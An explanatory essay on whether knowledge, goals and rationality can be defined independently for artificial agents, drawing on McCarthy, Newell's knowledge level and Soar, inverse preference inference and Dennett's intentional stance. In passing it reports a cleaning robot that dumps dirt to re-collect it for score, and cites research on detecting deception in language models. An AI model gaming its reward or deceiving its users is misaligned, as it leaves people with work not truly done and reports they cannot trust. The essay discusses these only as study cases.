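# Can Knowledge, Goals and Rationality Be Defined Independently for Artificial Agents?

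## What does it mean to define knowledge, goals and rationality independently?

In artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of mind, an agent is a system that someone describes as choosing actions in an environment. An agent's behaviour is usually explained by what it knows, what it wants, and the assumption that it acts sensibly on both. People explain one another this way (she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry), and AI researchers explain programs and robots the same way. But each of the three tends to be defined in terms of the others. Acting sensibly means pursuing what one wants in the way one's information supports. Wanting something means, roughly, being disposed to do whatever one thinks will bring it about. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows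 from a principle of rationality. Whether the three can be defined independently depends largely on what "independently" means.

On the most common philosophical account, according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a belief is an attitude towards the truth of a proposition. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines a rational agent as one that selects the action it can expect to score best on some measure of success, given what it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designer built in. A rational action can therefore turn out badly. In the chapter's example, a man crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend, and a cargo door falls off an airliner and crushes him. His decision to cross was still rational, because he had no reason to expect the accident.

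Ascription means attributing a belief, a goal or some other mental quality to a system. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that an ascription to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He argued that ascription can help even an engineer who has the complete program listing, because the listing does not show the program's state at a given moment, a full simulation may run too slowly to be useful, and beliefs and goals may be easier to follow than code.

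Talk of beliefs and goals therefore belongs to a level of description, a vocabulary for discussing a system while ignoring much of what lies underneath. Someone writing a compiler works with the computer's instruction set and can forget about logic gates, and someone designing with logic gates can usually forget the physics of the transistor. McCarthy pointed out that mental descriptions are less self-contained, because nobody can fully predict a person from beliefs and wishes alone, whereas a programmer can predict a program's output without looking at the circuits. Even so, some researchers have wanted to start from the mental description. Kirsh (1983), in an Oxford doctoral thesis on the foundations of cognitive science, examined a programme in which researchers first interpret a system as a rational being with knowledge and goals, then infer what sort of control system could implement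 them.

### A robot and two doors

Suppose a robot that can recharge itself stands in front of two doors, A and B. The charger is behind A. Both doors work, and the robot opens B.

One explanation is that the robot wants to charge and chooses sensibly, but wrongly believes the charger is behind B. Another is that it knows where the charger is and wants to avoid it, perhaps because its designer penalised time spent standing still. A third is that it has a true belief about where the charger is and wants to charge, but a fault in its planning makes it take the option it rates lowest.

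By the textbook's definition, only the robot that chooses badly is irrational. The misinformed robot chooses correctly given its evidence, and so does the robot that wants to avoid charging, if we accept that goal. Errors can also cancel out. A robot that wrongly believes the charger is behind B and also wants to avoid charging will open A, just as a robot with no errors would. So the right action does not show that the belief, goal and choice behind it were all right.

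### Knowledge and belief

Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, would deny that the robot in the first of these stories "knows" the charger is behind B, because they hold that nobody can know what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, on which a subject knows a proposition when the proposition is true, the subject believes it, and the subject is justified in believing it. The last condition excludes lucky guesses. A man who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

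These conditions still seem to count some beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. If door A had a window, the robot's camera might pick up a vending machine that looks just like the charger, while the real charger stood hidden behind the machine. The robot's belief that there is a charger behind A would be true, and ordinary perception would have produced it, yet most epistemologists would deny that the robot knows. Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to deal with such cases, but no analysis has won wide acceptance. Some also recognise a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief. A teacher who asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria probably wants to count correct answers, however the pupils came by them.

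AI researchers often use "knowledge" even more loosely. Newell acknowledged that AI treats all knowledge as liable to error but still calls its creations knowledge systems, so from philosophy's standpoint the field deals only in belief systems. In his usage, the misinformed robot has the knowledge that the charger is behind B. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026), a position paper on how language models should store information, still uses "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably. Other current work depends on the distinction. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) studies whether a language model will confirm that a user believes something even when the belief is false, a question that makes sense only if belief and fact can differ.

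How hard it is to establish independence depends on whether we are defining "belief" or "knowledge". To define belief without mentioning goals, we have to say what makes an internal state or a pattern of behaviour count as the belief that the charger is behind A. Knowledge in the philosopher's sense also requires truth and some sort of justification. These additional requirements don't seem to depend on what the robot wants, since the charger is in the same place whether or not the robot wants it.

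### Three senses of independence

Goals are *conceptually* independent of belief and rationality if we can define, for example, what it means for the robot to want to charge without mentioning what it believes or how well it chooses. McCarthy doubted that such definitions would always work. He wrote that some mental qualities "are best defined jointly with related qualities", and that beliefs and goals may be such a pair.

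*Evidential* independence holds if an investigator can work out the robot's goals from the available data without first assuming what it believes or how it chooses. *Structural* independence holds if the robot has separate parts for its beliefs, its goals and choosing between actions.

People easily make the mistake of inferring one of these claims from another, particularly "we can define goals separately" from "there is a separate part for goals". A few cases show why the inference fails.

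*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the clearest case of concepts that are separate even though the evidence for them is entangled. It describes a program that infers what an agent values from the agent's walk across a small grid of streets towards a place to eat. The model of the agent has separate parameters for how much it likes each outcome, how probable it thinks different states of the world are, how random its choices are, and how strongly nearby rewards tempt it. These parameters are mathematically distinct. For example, one can understand a probability distribution over whether a restaurant is open or closed without knowing anything about the agent's taste in food.

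The walks do not reveal the agent's knowledge, goals and rationality separately, though. In one episode the agent takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian café. It may have been avoiding a doughnut shop it would have found hard to resist, moving more or less at random, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. What an observer can infer about the agent's goal depends on what the observer assumes about its beliefs. If the program's model of the agent includes a firm belief that the noodle shop was open, the route is best explained by a strong liking for noodles. If the model includes no such belief, the route gives no information about whether the agent likes noodles.

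Assumptions about rationality have a similar effect. In another set of episodes, the agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. From the same three walks, the program that accounts for temptation gives a probability of only 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This program, built by Evans and colleagues, assigns probabilities to combinations of belief, preference and bias, starting from prior assumptions about which combinations are likely. They report that human judges explain such walks in much the same way. The program infers belief, preference and bias together, and never infers one without some assumption about the others.

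Parts can be separate while definitions are not. Newell described a goal as a body of knowledge about a state of affairs, set apart from the agent's other knowledge so that it can enter into behaviour in its own way, as the thing the agent strives to realise. The goal has its own compartment and still gets its definition from knowledge. (He meant compartments in the description. Looked at as a program, he expected an intelligent system to be a patchwork of interlocking structures, with no promise of one subsystem per concept.)

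A robot could have a map file, a target file and a planner that reads both, all structurally independent. The target file might contain a single line, "robot at charger". In the map file, the same line would be a false belief about where the robot is now. In the target file, it counts as a goal because the planner uses the map to steer the robot towards the situation it describes. Explaining why the line is a goal therefore already involves belief and choice.

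The same robot shows that there can be separate evidence for goals and knowledge even when their definitions depend on each other. An engineer who opens the target file can read the goal without looking at the map. But somebody first had to establish that the planner treats this file as a target, presumably by studying the files and the planner together. An observer in the corridor sees only a robot opening door B. *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the agent function, which pairs every possible history of inputs with an action, from the agent program that carries it out. A different program, a simple table with the entry "at the doors, open B", would produce the same action as the map, the target and the planner.

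People may describe a machine as having knowledge and goals even when it has no obvious parts that correspond to them. Course notes from Rutgers quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks on Herbert, a robot that wandered into offices and stole empty soda cans from desks. An observer would naturally say that Herbert wanted the can and knew it was there. Yet the modules producing its behaviour did not communicate with one another internally, and none held the belief "there is a can here" for the rest of the machine to use. The can-finder lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm's own routines monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would retract just as if the robot had found it.

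Whether Herbert really has that belief depends on whether the definition of belief requires internal structure, and philosophers disagree about this. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that representationalists take believing or desiring something to mean having an internal representation with that content and the right causal powers. Herbert does badly by that standard. Dispositionalists define belief by its correspondence to behaviour, which is easier for Herbert to satisfy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) favours a functional or interpretational view for language models, partly because it is more liberal. Requiring a representation does not by itself make belief and desire conceptually independent. A belief that the robot is at the charger and a desire to be there have the same content, so they must differ in their causal powers, and an account of how a desire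 causes action will probably have to mention beliefs.

### One wrong door, several repairs

The distinctions matter partly because different explanations of the wrong door call for different remedies. A robot with a false belief needs a corrected map or a better sensor. One that wants to avoid charging needs a different objective, and one that chooses badly needs work on its planner. Applying the wrong remedy can be worse than doing nothing. Correcting the map of a robot that wants to avoid charging will help it avoid chargers more reliably, and strengthening the goal of charging in a robot with a false map will make it head for door B more persistently.

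McCarthy thought this kind of diagnosis was one of the best reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines. Suppose a time-sharing computer, which divides its time among many users, refuses to run somebody's program. The system might believe that the user does not want to run, that he has just run, or that his quota is exhausted. McCarthy noted that someone can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of how the program works internally.

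He also reported a case in which the method did not find the fault. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he considered two false beliefs that might explain it. The upstairs thermostat might believe that it was too cold upstairs, or the furnace thermostat might believe that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve was stuck. The door robot could fail in a similar way. If door A had jammed, or the robot's arm could reach only to the right, its belief, goal and choice might all be in order and it would still end up at B.

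An agent with a flawed objective can easily look stupid. *Intelligent Agents* describes a cleaning robot that is scored on how much dirt it picks up, so it cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back out and cleans it up again. A better planner would only make the robot do this faster. The score needs to change, for instance to reward a clean floor.

For a language model, the diagnosis affects whether a false statement counts as a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that classifying behaviour as deceptive depends on what the model believes, which is hard to establish because a change of context may alter the model's beliefs or merely prompt it to play a role. Errors are also harder to repair if knowledge, goals and rationality are not separate. An engineer can correct one line of the door robot's map, but *Semantic Bayesian World Models* contends that nobody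 can isolate and update a single belief in a pure language model, because such models store knowledge as statistical association between strings. This claim about structure is contested, and the paper itself says that a pure language model would refute it if the model's degrees of belief stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation, and across everything those beliefs entail.

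## What did Newell mean by the knowledge level?

Newell gave *The Knowledge Level* at Stanford in August 1980 as the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and it appeared in print in 1981 and again in 1982. Confusion about representation, meaning the data structures in which a program holds its problem and its information about the world, led Newell to ask what knowledge is. He observed that AI researchers used "representation" almost as a technical term but used "knowledge" informally, for whatever a representation has.

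One sign of the confusion was that researchers were in awe of certain puzzles. In one, the task is to cover a chessboard that is missing two diagonally opposite corners with dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. This is impossible, but a program that tries every arrangement will take practically forever to find that out. Representing the board as a count of colours makes the problem easy. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Nobody knew how to make a program find that representation for itself, and many people concluded that finding it must take some new kind of intelligence. Newell thought they were treating representation as a little person inside the machine who did the real thinking.

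In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a formulation of logic suited to machines, and for about five years many researchers hoped it would serve as a general reasoning engine. It turned out to be too weak to prove theorems that people find hard or to plan a robot's actions, and the disappointment left a widespread impression that logic itself was bad for AI. Later, Ron Brachman and Brian Smith sent a long questionnaire to people working on knowledge representation. They received about eighty replies and found no consensus on any question of substance.

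Newell separated what a system knows from how it stores and uses that knowledge, and gave knowledge its own level of description.

### The levels of a computer

Newell defined a level strictly, as more than a convenient vocabulary. Each level has a medium that the system processes, components that do the processing, laws of composition that determine how the components fit together, and laws of behaviour that determine what the assembled system does. Computer engineers already worked with a standard series of levels: devices such as transistors, then circuits, then logic (whose upper part, the register-transfer level, operates on whole strings of bits), then programs. Newell called the level of programs and data structures the symbol level.

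Engineers can define a level on its own terms, without mentioning the levels below. They can also define it by reducing it to the level below, for example by showing how registers and the paths between them carry out each instruction in a program. Newell regarded neither definition as more fundamental, but he thought both had to exist and agree.

In his knowledge level hypothesis, Newell proposed that one more level of this kind exists immediately above the symbol level. Its medium is knowledge and its law of behaviour is a principle of rationality.

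| | Register-transfer level | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Digital system | Computer | Agent |
| Medium | Strings of bits | Symbols and expressions | Knowledge |
| Components | Registers, functional units | Memories, operations | Goals, actions, bodies of knowledge |
| Laws of composition | Transfer paths | Designation, association | None |
| Laws of behaviour | Logical operations | Sequential interpretation | Principle of rationality |

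Newell thought the knowledge level, like any other level, could be defined on its own terms as well as reduced to the level below. He could therefore say that knowledge is definable independently of the symbol level, the machinery underneath it. This doesn't settle whether knowledge can be defined independently of goals and rationality, and Newell leaned towards thinking it can't. He wrote that knowledge is "intimately linked with rationality", and that it is unclear in what sense a system without rationality could have knowledge.

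### The principle of rationality

The principle is that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. This connects knowledge and goals directly to action without specifying a mechanism. In simple cases, an observer who knows the agent's goals, knowledge and available actions can work out what the agent will do.

The principle does not settle less simple cases on its own, so Newell added auxiliary principles. In these, to "select" an action means to put it into a set of candidates, one of which the agent then performs. Sel(G) is the set of actions that the agent knows will lead to goal G. Suppose the door robot wants to charge and now faces three doors, A, B and C, and it knows that both A and B open into the room with the charger. Sel(charge) is then {A, B}. By Newell's principle of equipotence of acceptable actions, both doors are equally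 good for this goal, so the observer can predict only that the robot will not open C.

A further goal may narrow the choice. If the robot also wants to stay off wet floors, and knows that the floor is wet just inside door A, then Sel(stay dry) is {B, C}. Under Newell's principle of joint goal satisfaction, the robot chooses from the intersection of the two sets, which is {B}, so the prediction becomes definite. Newell suggested that general goals such as saving effort or keeping things simple often settle the choice between equal actions in this way.

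But the intersection may be empty. If the robot's other goal is to fetch a parcel that lies behind C, then one goal gives {A, B}, the other gives {C}, and no door serves both. Newell allowed that one can then give the agent preferences between goals and, where outcomes are uncertain, use expected values or a rule of minimising the worst possible loss. These methods were already well studied in game theory and decision theory. He did not believe that they led to a principle that always determines the action. He conceded in a footnote that a formal theory of utility can be made to do so, but only by abandoning the attempt to explain action through knowledge.

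The technical sense of "select" also deals with the jammed door. An agent's body and surroundings limit what it does, but these limits affect what it selects only if it knows about them. A robot that doesn't know B has jammed still selects B. The prediction about selection is therefore correct even though the door stays shut. This is convenient for the theory, because an observer in the corridor sees only the door.

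### How the new level differs from the others

The knowledge level lacks four features that all the familiar levels share. At those levels, a system's variety comes from the many ways of assembling a few types of component. Its overall behaviour results from each component working locally on its own input. A complete description, together with the starting conditions, determines what the system will do. The medium is a passive state of matter, such as a voltage in a register, which stays as it is until a component changes it. Newell called these differences surprises, but he thought the notion of a level could be extended to include the knowledge level.

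At the knowledge level, an agent has almost no structure. It always consists of a body that can act, a body of knowledge and a set of goals, and nobody can build a more complicated agent by combining more of these parts. The body of knowledge has no capacity limit or internal arrangement, and whatever enters it stays there. Agents therefore differ only in what they know, what they want and what they can physically do. The level appealed to Newell because an observer should be able to predict an agent's behavior without knowing anything about its internal workings.

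At the knowledge level an agent has no internal parts, so the law of behaviour has to apply to the agent as a whole. Newell pointed out that physics has global laws too. Light travelling between two points takes the path that needs the least time (Fermat's principle), and this is compatible with explaining the light's path by local causes. The comparison is only partial, because Fermat's principle picks out an extreme value, whereas the principle of rationality only links actions to goals through knowledge and contains no notion of a best action.

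Newell used Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* to illustrate how the knowledge level can fail to determine behaviour. A king puts the princess's lover on trial in a public arena. The lover must open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a lady he will marry. The princess finds out what is behind each door, and that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. She nods slightly towards one door, and her lover goes straight to it. Stockton ends by asking which door she chose.

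In Newell's terms, the princess's wish that her lover should live gives one candidate action, and her wish that her rival should not have him gives the other, so the intersection is empty. More information would not help her, since she knows exactly what is behind each door, and a complete account of her knowledge would not help an observer predict her choice. Newell said that the dilemma was hers and not a fault of the model. She did resolve it, but the knowledge level may not be able to describe how. The lover's choice is much easier to predict. He wants to live and is sure that her nod points to safety, so the principle of rationality predicts that he will open that door, and the prediction holds even if she has sent him to the tiger.

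Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete", meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may be describable only at the symbol level. Andrew Basden, an information systems researcher who otherwise admired the theory, thought this claim was its weakest part. In *The Knowledge Level – The First Twenty Years* (2001), he asked where determinacy is lost if everything below the knowledge level is determinate, and objected that a level with gaps no longer fully functions as a level.

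The puzzle about lost determinacy seems to have a fairly simple answer. Two symbol systems with the same knowledge and goals can still break ties or settle conflicts differently. The knowledge-level description leaves out whatever makes the difference, so we should expect that description to fit more than one course of action. Basden's other complaint is harder to answer, since it comes close to McCarthy's point that mental descriptions are less self-contained than descriptions of programs. Newell accepted this. He described everyday psychology as a mixture, in which we reason from what people know and want while allowing for their forgetting things and thinking less well under stress. Basden reports that in 1990 Newell began to call a level "weak" when lower-level considerations help determine what happens next.

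The missing physical medium follows from how Newell defined knowledge.

### The observer and the agent

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour. The definition identifies knowledge by what it does, without specifying its form or location. Newell admitted that this might seem a perverse way to define anything, and he explained it with a diagram of two agents.

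An observer ascribes some knowledge K and some goals G to an agent. Physically, the agent has a symbol system S, a set of data structures together with the processes that use them, and S makes it act as it would if it had K and G. The observer's own knowledge includes K and the fact that the agent knows K, and likewise for G. But physically the observer has only another symbol system, S′, which calculates what an agent with K and G would do. No physical structure in either the agent or the observer *is* the knowledge.

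The observer's task is easier because most of K is about an environment that observer and agent share. To predict what the robot will do, the observer can imagine wanting to charge, look at the doors, and decide which one they would open. They can rely on their own reasoning and need no theory of how the robot computes. They do need to know the robot's goals, which they can't observe directly, but Newell thought that goals were fairly stable and that one could infer them from behaviour or, with adult humans, ask.

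Newell distinguished knowledge from S because he held that no finite structure can contain what an agent knows about the world. He asked his audience to think of a chess position and all the propositions about it that might affect a good player's move, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it can do so next move, and what happens if the bishop moves first or the rook is taken. The list has no obvious end. One could picture the player's knowledge as a table that gives an action for each combination of a goal and a state of the world, but the table would have to be infinite. A real player has a finite stock of structures and generates entries as needed.

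Newell himself raised the objection that a finite player looking at a finite position cannot have infinite knowledge. He replied that nobody can state a bound on the knowledge from the outside. An observer with an accurate model of the player's processing might be able to, but the knowledge level leaves processing out. This reply shows only that the observer cannot say where the player's knowledge stops, not that it has no limit. On Newell's account, the extent of an agent's knowledge depends partly on what the observer doesn't know about the agent, which is awkward for his claim that the knowledge level is real.

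### Does an agent know everything that follows from what it knows?

The same line of thought led Newell to claim that an agent holding a set of logical expressions, L₁ to Lₙ, knows everything that can be inferred from all of them together. Logicians call this the logical closure of the set. Most philosophers had given up this claim.

The closure claim is plainly false of human beings. Someone who learns the axioms of geometry does not thereby know every theorem. Jaakko Hintikka, in his formal work on knowledge, and Robert Moore, in AI, both insisted that a person can know P, and know that P implies Q, without knowing Q. Newell was aware of this but accepted the claim anyway, because he considered the knowledge level only an approximation. He thought it worked well for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of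 figures, but poorly for predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will work out from a new set of axioms in a few minutes.

Newell acknowledged that an appeal to approximation can excuse any failure. He thought his own appeal was legitimate because a second, better approximation was available. AI researchers had spent a quarter of a century working out how systems search for solutions and retrieve information at the symbol level, and models of that kind could explain where and why the knowledge level would fail. This seems right as a general defence. Physicists can justify assuming frictionless planes because they also have a theory of friction. But the defence makes the closure claim only as good as the symbol-level theory behind it, and for most people and many machines an observer has no such theory.

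It also matters whose expressions go into the closure. McCarthy had set a puzzle in which a program learns that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number, and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number, because Pat may not know that the two numbers are the same. Newell thought the program could solve the puzzle by modelling Pat as a separate agent with a separate store of knowledge. Pat then knows whatever follows from Pat's store, but the fact that the two numbers are the same is in the program's store.

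Contradictions cause further trouble, because in standard logic every proposition follows from a contradiction. If the robot's map contained both "the charger is behind A" and "the charger is not behind A", its closure would include every proposition, including that each door leads to the charger and that none does. By the principle of rationality, the robot would then select every action available to it. Newell listed contradiction among the known difficulties with logic and mentioned two responses, developing new logics or using logic with a limited scope inside a larger system. He also denied that logic was special. Pictures, theories and remembered scenes could all serve as a basis for ascribing knowledge, and in those cases the rule was that observers ascribe whatever they could learn from the structure. Under this rule, a better-informed observer would ascribe more knowledge to the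 same machine.

### Representation = Knowledge + Access

Separating knowledge from the structures that hold it let Newell define a representation as a symbol-level system that encodes a body of knowledge and makes it available for choosing actions. His slogan for this was "Representation = Knowledge + Access". Access takes computation, so every representation makes some parts of the knowledge easier to reach than others.

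The closure claim makes the domino puzzle less mysterious. The rules imply that nobody can cover the mutilated board, so a solver who has the rules "knows" this before starting. The two ways of representing the board differ in how much work it takes to extract that knowledge. Finding a representation that makes this easy may be very hard, but the difficulty is in accessing knowledge the solver already has.

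Newell thought the dispute over logic could be settled in the same way. Resolution had failed as a means of access because it was too slow, but logic could still be the right tool for analysing what a representation contains, whether the representation is a chess program's data structure or a network of linked concepts. He reported that he had once suggested to McCarthy in public that logic was for analysing knowledge and not for the agent's own reasoning, and that McCarthy "denied it flat out".

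The distinction also separated research that captured new knowledge from research that improved processing. MYCIN, a medical consultation program, was important mainly because it captured what medical experts know, and its processing adapted familiar methods. Hans Berliner's backgammon program improved radically through a better way of combining many local evaluations of a position, but researchers learned nothing new about backgammon from it.

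Ordinary talk about programs fits this scheme quite well. When programmers say that a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that running its current processes on its current data would never produce the right move. If somebody rearranges the program and it starts to find the move, Newell would suspect that the rearrangement had also added some of the programmer's own knowledge.

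### Why Newell thought the level was real

Newell insisted that levels exist "as much as anything exists" and are more than points of view. He thought Daniel Dennett's account of beliefs and desires was aimed at exactly the same class of systems, but noted that in Dennett's version the level belonged to the observer. Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, draw a similar contrast with the neuroscientist David Marr, whose three levels (what a system computes, by what procedure, and in what hardware) are usually understood as ways of inquiring into a system. They point out that Newell was still calling a system level "a property of nature" in 1990.

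Newell's argument depended on the difference between a level and a mere abstraction. We can abstract from any object by describing its mass and ignoring its looks, but only some circuits have a logic level. In many others, the voltages vary continuously and there are no bits to find. Until engineers reliably built circuits with a logic level, it was an open question whether anybody could. As Newell put it, "Nature has a say in whether a technology can exist". He considered the existence of the knowledge level a scientific claim of the same sort, which might turn out to be "dead wrong".

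The argument for the knowledge level's reality carries over only if some symbol systems lack a knowledge level. Newell seems to have accepted this when he said that the systems with a knowledge level are the rational, goal-directed ones. But he also said that the knowledge level is useful for predicting and understanding all computer programs. If every program has a knowledge-level description, then describing programs this way looks more like describing objects by their mass, and the argument no longer applies. His best answer is probably the one he hinted at near the end of the address, that systems are rational to the extent that they approximate a knowledge-level description. Then even a payroll program can have a knowledge-level description that fits it poorly, and the factual question about any system is how much of its behaviour the description covers.

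Young and West prefer to read Newell as a pragmatist, for whom the reality of a concept is tied to its practical effects. They take the knowledge level to be real in some contexts and not in others, borrowing the idea that a cognitive structure counts as real when the conditions under which it works predictably are met. This reading fits Newell's examples well, since the bedroom meets the conditions and the new axioms do not, but it is weaker than what he wrote.

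### Approximating the ideal in Soar

The idea was applied most directly in Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed set of memories and mechanisms in which researchers can build many different agents. Soar's developers had described it as a basis for general intelligence, and they needed to say what that meant. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) objected to using a list of the abilities that a generally intelligent system should have, because nobody can say why an item belongs on the list or what the list leaves out.

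They instead defined a system as intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system, which brings everything it knows to bear on every goal. Perfect intelligence would require having no internal resource limits, so no physical system can reach it if it has to decide in time, over many goals and a large body of knowledge. They defined generality separately, as the range of goals a system can have, of knowledge it can acquire and use, and of interactions it can have with its environment.

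This definition, which they admitted was "not uncontroversial", has odd consequences. Learning new facts does not in itself make a system more intelligent, and may make it less so if it cannot use them all. A thermostat that always acts on its one piece of knowledge would come close to perfect intelligence but have almost no generality. That may be why they asked about *general* intelligence, which requires a good approximation across a sufficiently broad set of goals and knowledge.

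Soar treats all pursuit of goals as search through a problem space, a set of possible states and the operators that lead from one state to another. Its long-term memory consists of productions, rules that retrieve information when their conditions match the contents of working memory. If the door robot ran on Soar and faced doors A and B, all the matching productions would fire at once, and this would continue until no more matched. Some of them would retrieve preferences, for example that opening A is better than opening B, or that it makes no difference which door is opened. (The preference for indifference corresponds fairly well to Newell's principle that all ways of reaching a goal are equally acceptable.) A fixed procedure would then read the preferences and choose.

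If the preferences left the two doors tied, Soar would reach an impasse and automatically set a subgoal of resolving it. It might then try each option in simulation, find that A leads to the charger, and record a preference for A. Soar would learn from this result through chunking. It would trace which items in working memory the result depended on and make a new production with those items as its conditions. The next time the robot faced the same doors, this production would supply the preference immediately.

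When a result of this kind follows from productions Soar already had, chunking gives the robot no new knowledge, at least according to the closure claim. It only lets the robot reach the answer faster. In the terms of Newell's slogan, chunking improves access without changing knowledge, which is what an architecture needs to come closer to the ideal with limited resources.

Chunking handles new information less well. Rosenbloom and colleagues looked at three kinds of knowledge: procedural (about the agent's own actions), episodic (about what has happened to it) and declarative (about what is true in the world). They judged that Soar supported procedural knowledge adequately, as its design partly intended, but that significant questions remained about the other two, mainly because Soar learned only through chunking. A chunk stores the result of working on a subgoal, so Soar can remember something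 it has merely been told only if the fact first appears as such a result. And a production fires only when its conditions match, so an agent can have a fact in long-term memory and fail to retrieve it when it matters, which an ideal knowledge-level system would never do.

Researchers still build agents in Soar. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes its use in robots, computer games and large simulations. A key hypothesis in the paper is that there is enough regularity above the level of neurons to capture what the human mind does. This hypothesis is about symbols and the brain, so Soar's success with it would not show that a distinct knowledge level also exists.

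Newell returned to the subject in a short paper, *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993), published after his death in July 1992. Many researchers had taken up the idea by then, and many more would in the following decade, but he was not entirely happy with its reception. Basden quotes him as saying that nobody had "even been intrigued with" the proposition that the knowledge level "was not invented". Daniel Bobrow, another AI researcher, recalled that Newell also regretted that nobody had worked out the distinction in technical detail.

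Newell also returned to problem spaces, which describe an agent in terms of states, desired states and knowledge for selecting operators. Such a description is more specific than the knowledge level but leaves out most of what a programmer would have to specify, so it seems to belong between the knowledge level and the symbol level. Newell assigned it to the symbol level because he knew of no way to have a genuine system level in between. If he had thought of levels as only useful ways of talking, he could have added one there.

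## How does the intentional stance define belief and desire?

In his 1971 article "Intentional Systems", the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how somebody playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle they could calculate the move from the charge in every component, but people mostly take this stance when something has broken. If a fuse has blown, for example, they can easily predict that the computer will not move at all. A player who takes the design stance ignores the physics and relies on knowing how the program works. If the program looks four moves ahead and adds up the value of the remaining pieces, the player could do the same sums by hand, although this might take years. A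 player who takes the intentional stance ignores the program as well. They look at the board, ask what a sensible opponent who wanted to win would do, and expect the computer to do it.

The easier stances assume more. The design stance fails if the machine has a fault. The intentional stance fails in that case and also when the machine runs perfectly but the program is bad at chess.

### From rationality to a prediction

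In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett described the intentional stance as a procedure. Young and West quote it from his later book *The Intentional Stance*. The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs the agent ought to have, "given its place in the world and its purpose", and then what desires it ought to have. Finally, the observer predicts that the agent will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

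Suppose someone playing chess against a computer attacks its bishop with a pawn. The player treats the computer as rational and credits it with the belief that the pawn can take the bishop, because the computer has information about the whole board and the threat matters to the game. They also credit it with a desire to win, and so with a desire to keep the bishop unless it can get something better in return. They predict that the computer will move the bishop, defend it or take the pawn.

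Each step relies on others. The beliefs that an agent "ought" to have are those that a sensible agent would form from its evidence, so the player must assume rationality to work them out. The player must also consider the computer's purpose, because countless things are true of any chess position, such as how many black pieces stand on white squares, and the player leaves out most of them as irrelevant to winning. Desires depend on beliefs in turn, because the computer has a reason to want the bishop moved only if it believes that the bishop is in danger. As with the robot at the wrong door, a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. If the computer leaves the bishop where it is, it may have missed the threat, found a better attack elsewhere, or be letting a child win.

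On Dennett's account, a system has beliefs if the procedure predicts its behaviour reliably across many situations, and it believes a particular proposition if the most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He used the procedure to define belief, not to detect beliefs that could be defined by other means. He therefore defined belief and desire together, in terms of rationality. His account also makes having beliefs depend on how well a description predicts behaviour, which invites the objection that beliefs are only a convenient fiction.

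### Are beliefs real patterns?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody can find by taking an object apart, but engineers still need to know where it is. Dennett contrasted it with a point he had made up, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. The two points are equally well defined, but only the centre of gravity helps describe the forces acting on an object. He thought beliefs were real in the way centres of gravity are, and called this view mild realism.

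Dennett used six pictures of 900 dots each to explain what makes such an abstraction a good one. The same program printed each picture in ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. Random noise then spoiled some of the pictures, affecting a different proportion of the dots in each. Someone can always send such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. They can also describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

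Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes about 90. Even with a short description of the bars added, the total is far below the 900 bits needed to send the whole picture. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 this way would take about 2,250 bits, far more than sending the whole picture. But a more efficient code can specify which dots are wrong in roughly 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern, though a faint one. If the noise has changed half the dots at random, no code of this kind saves any bits. One of the six pictures was this noisy, and Dennett denied that being made by the same program was enough for it to still contain the pattern.

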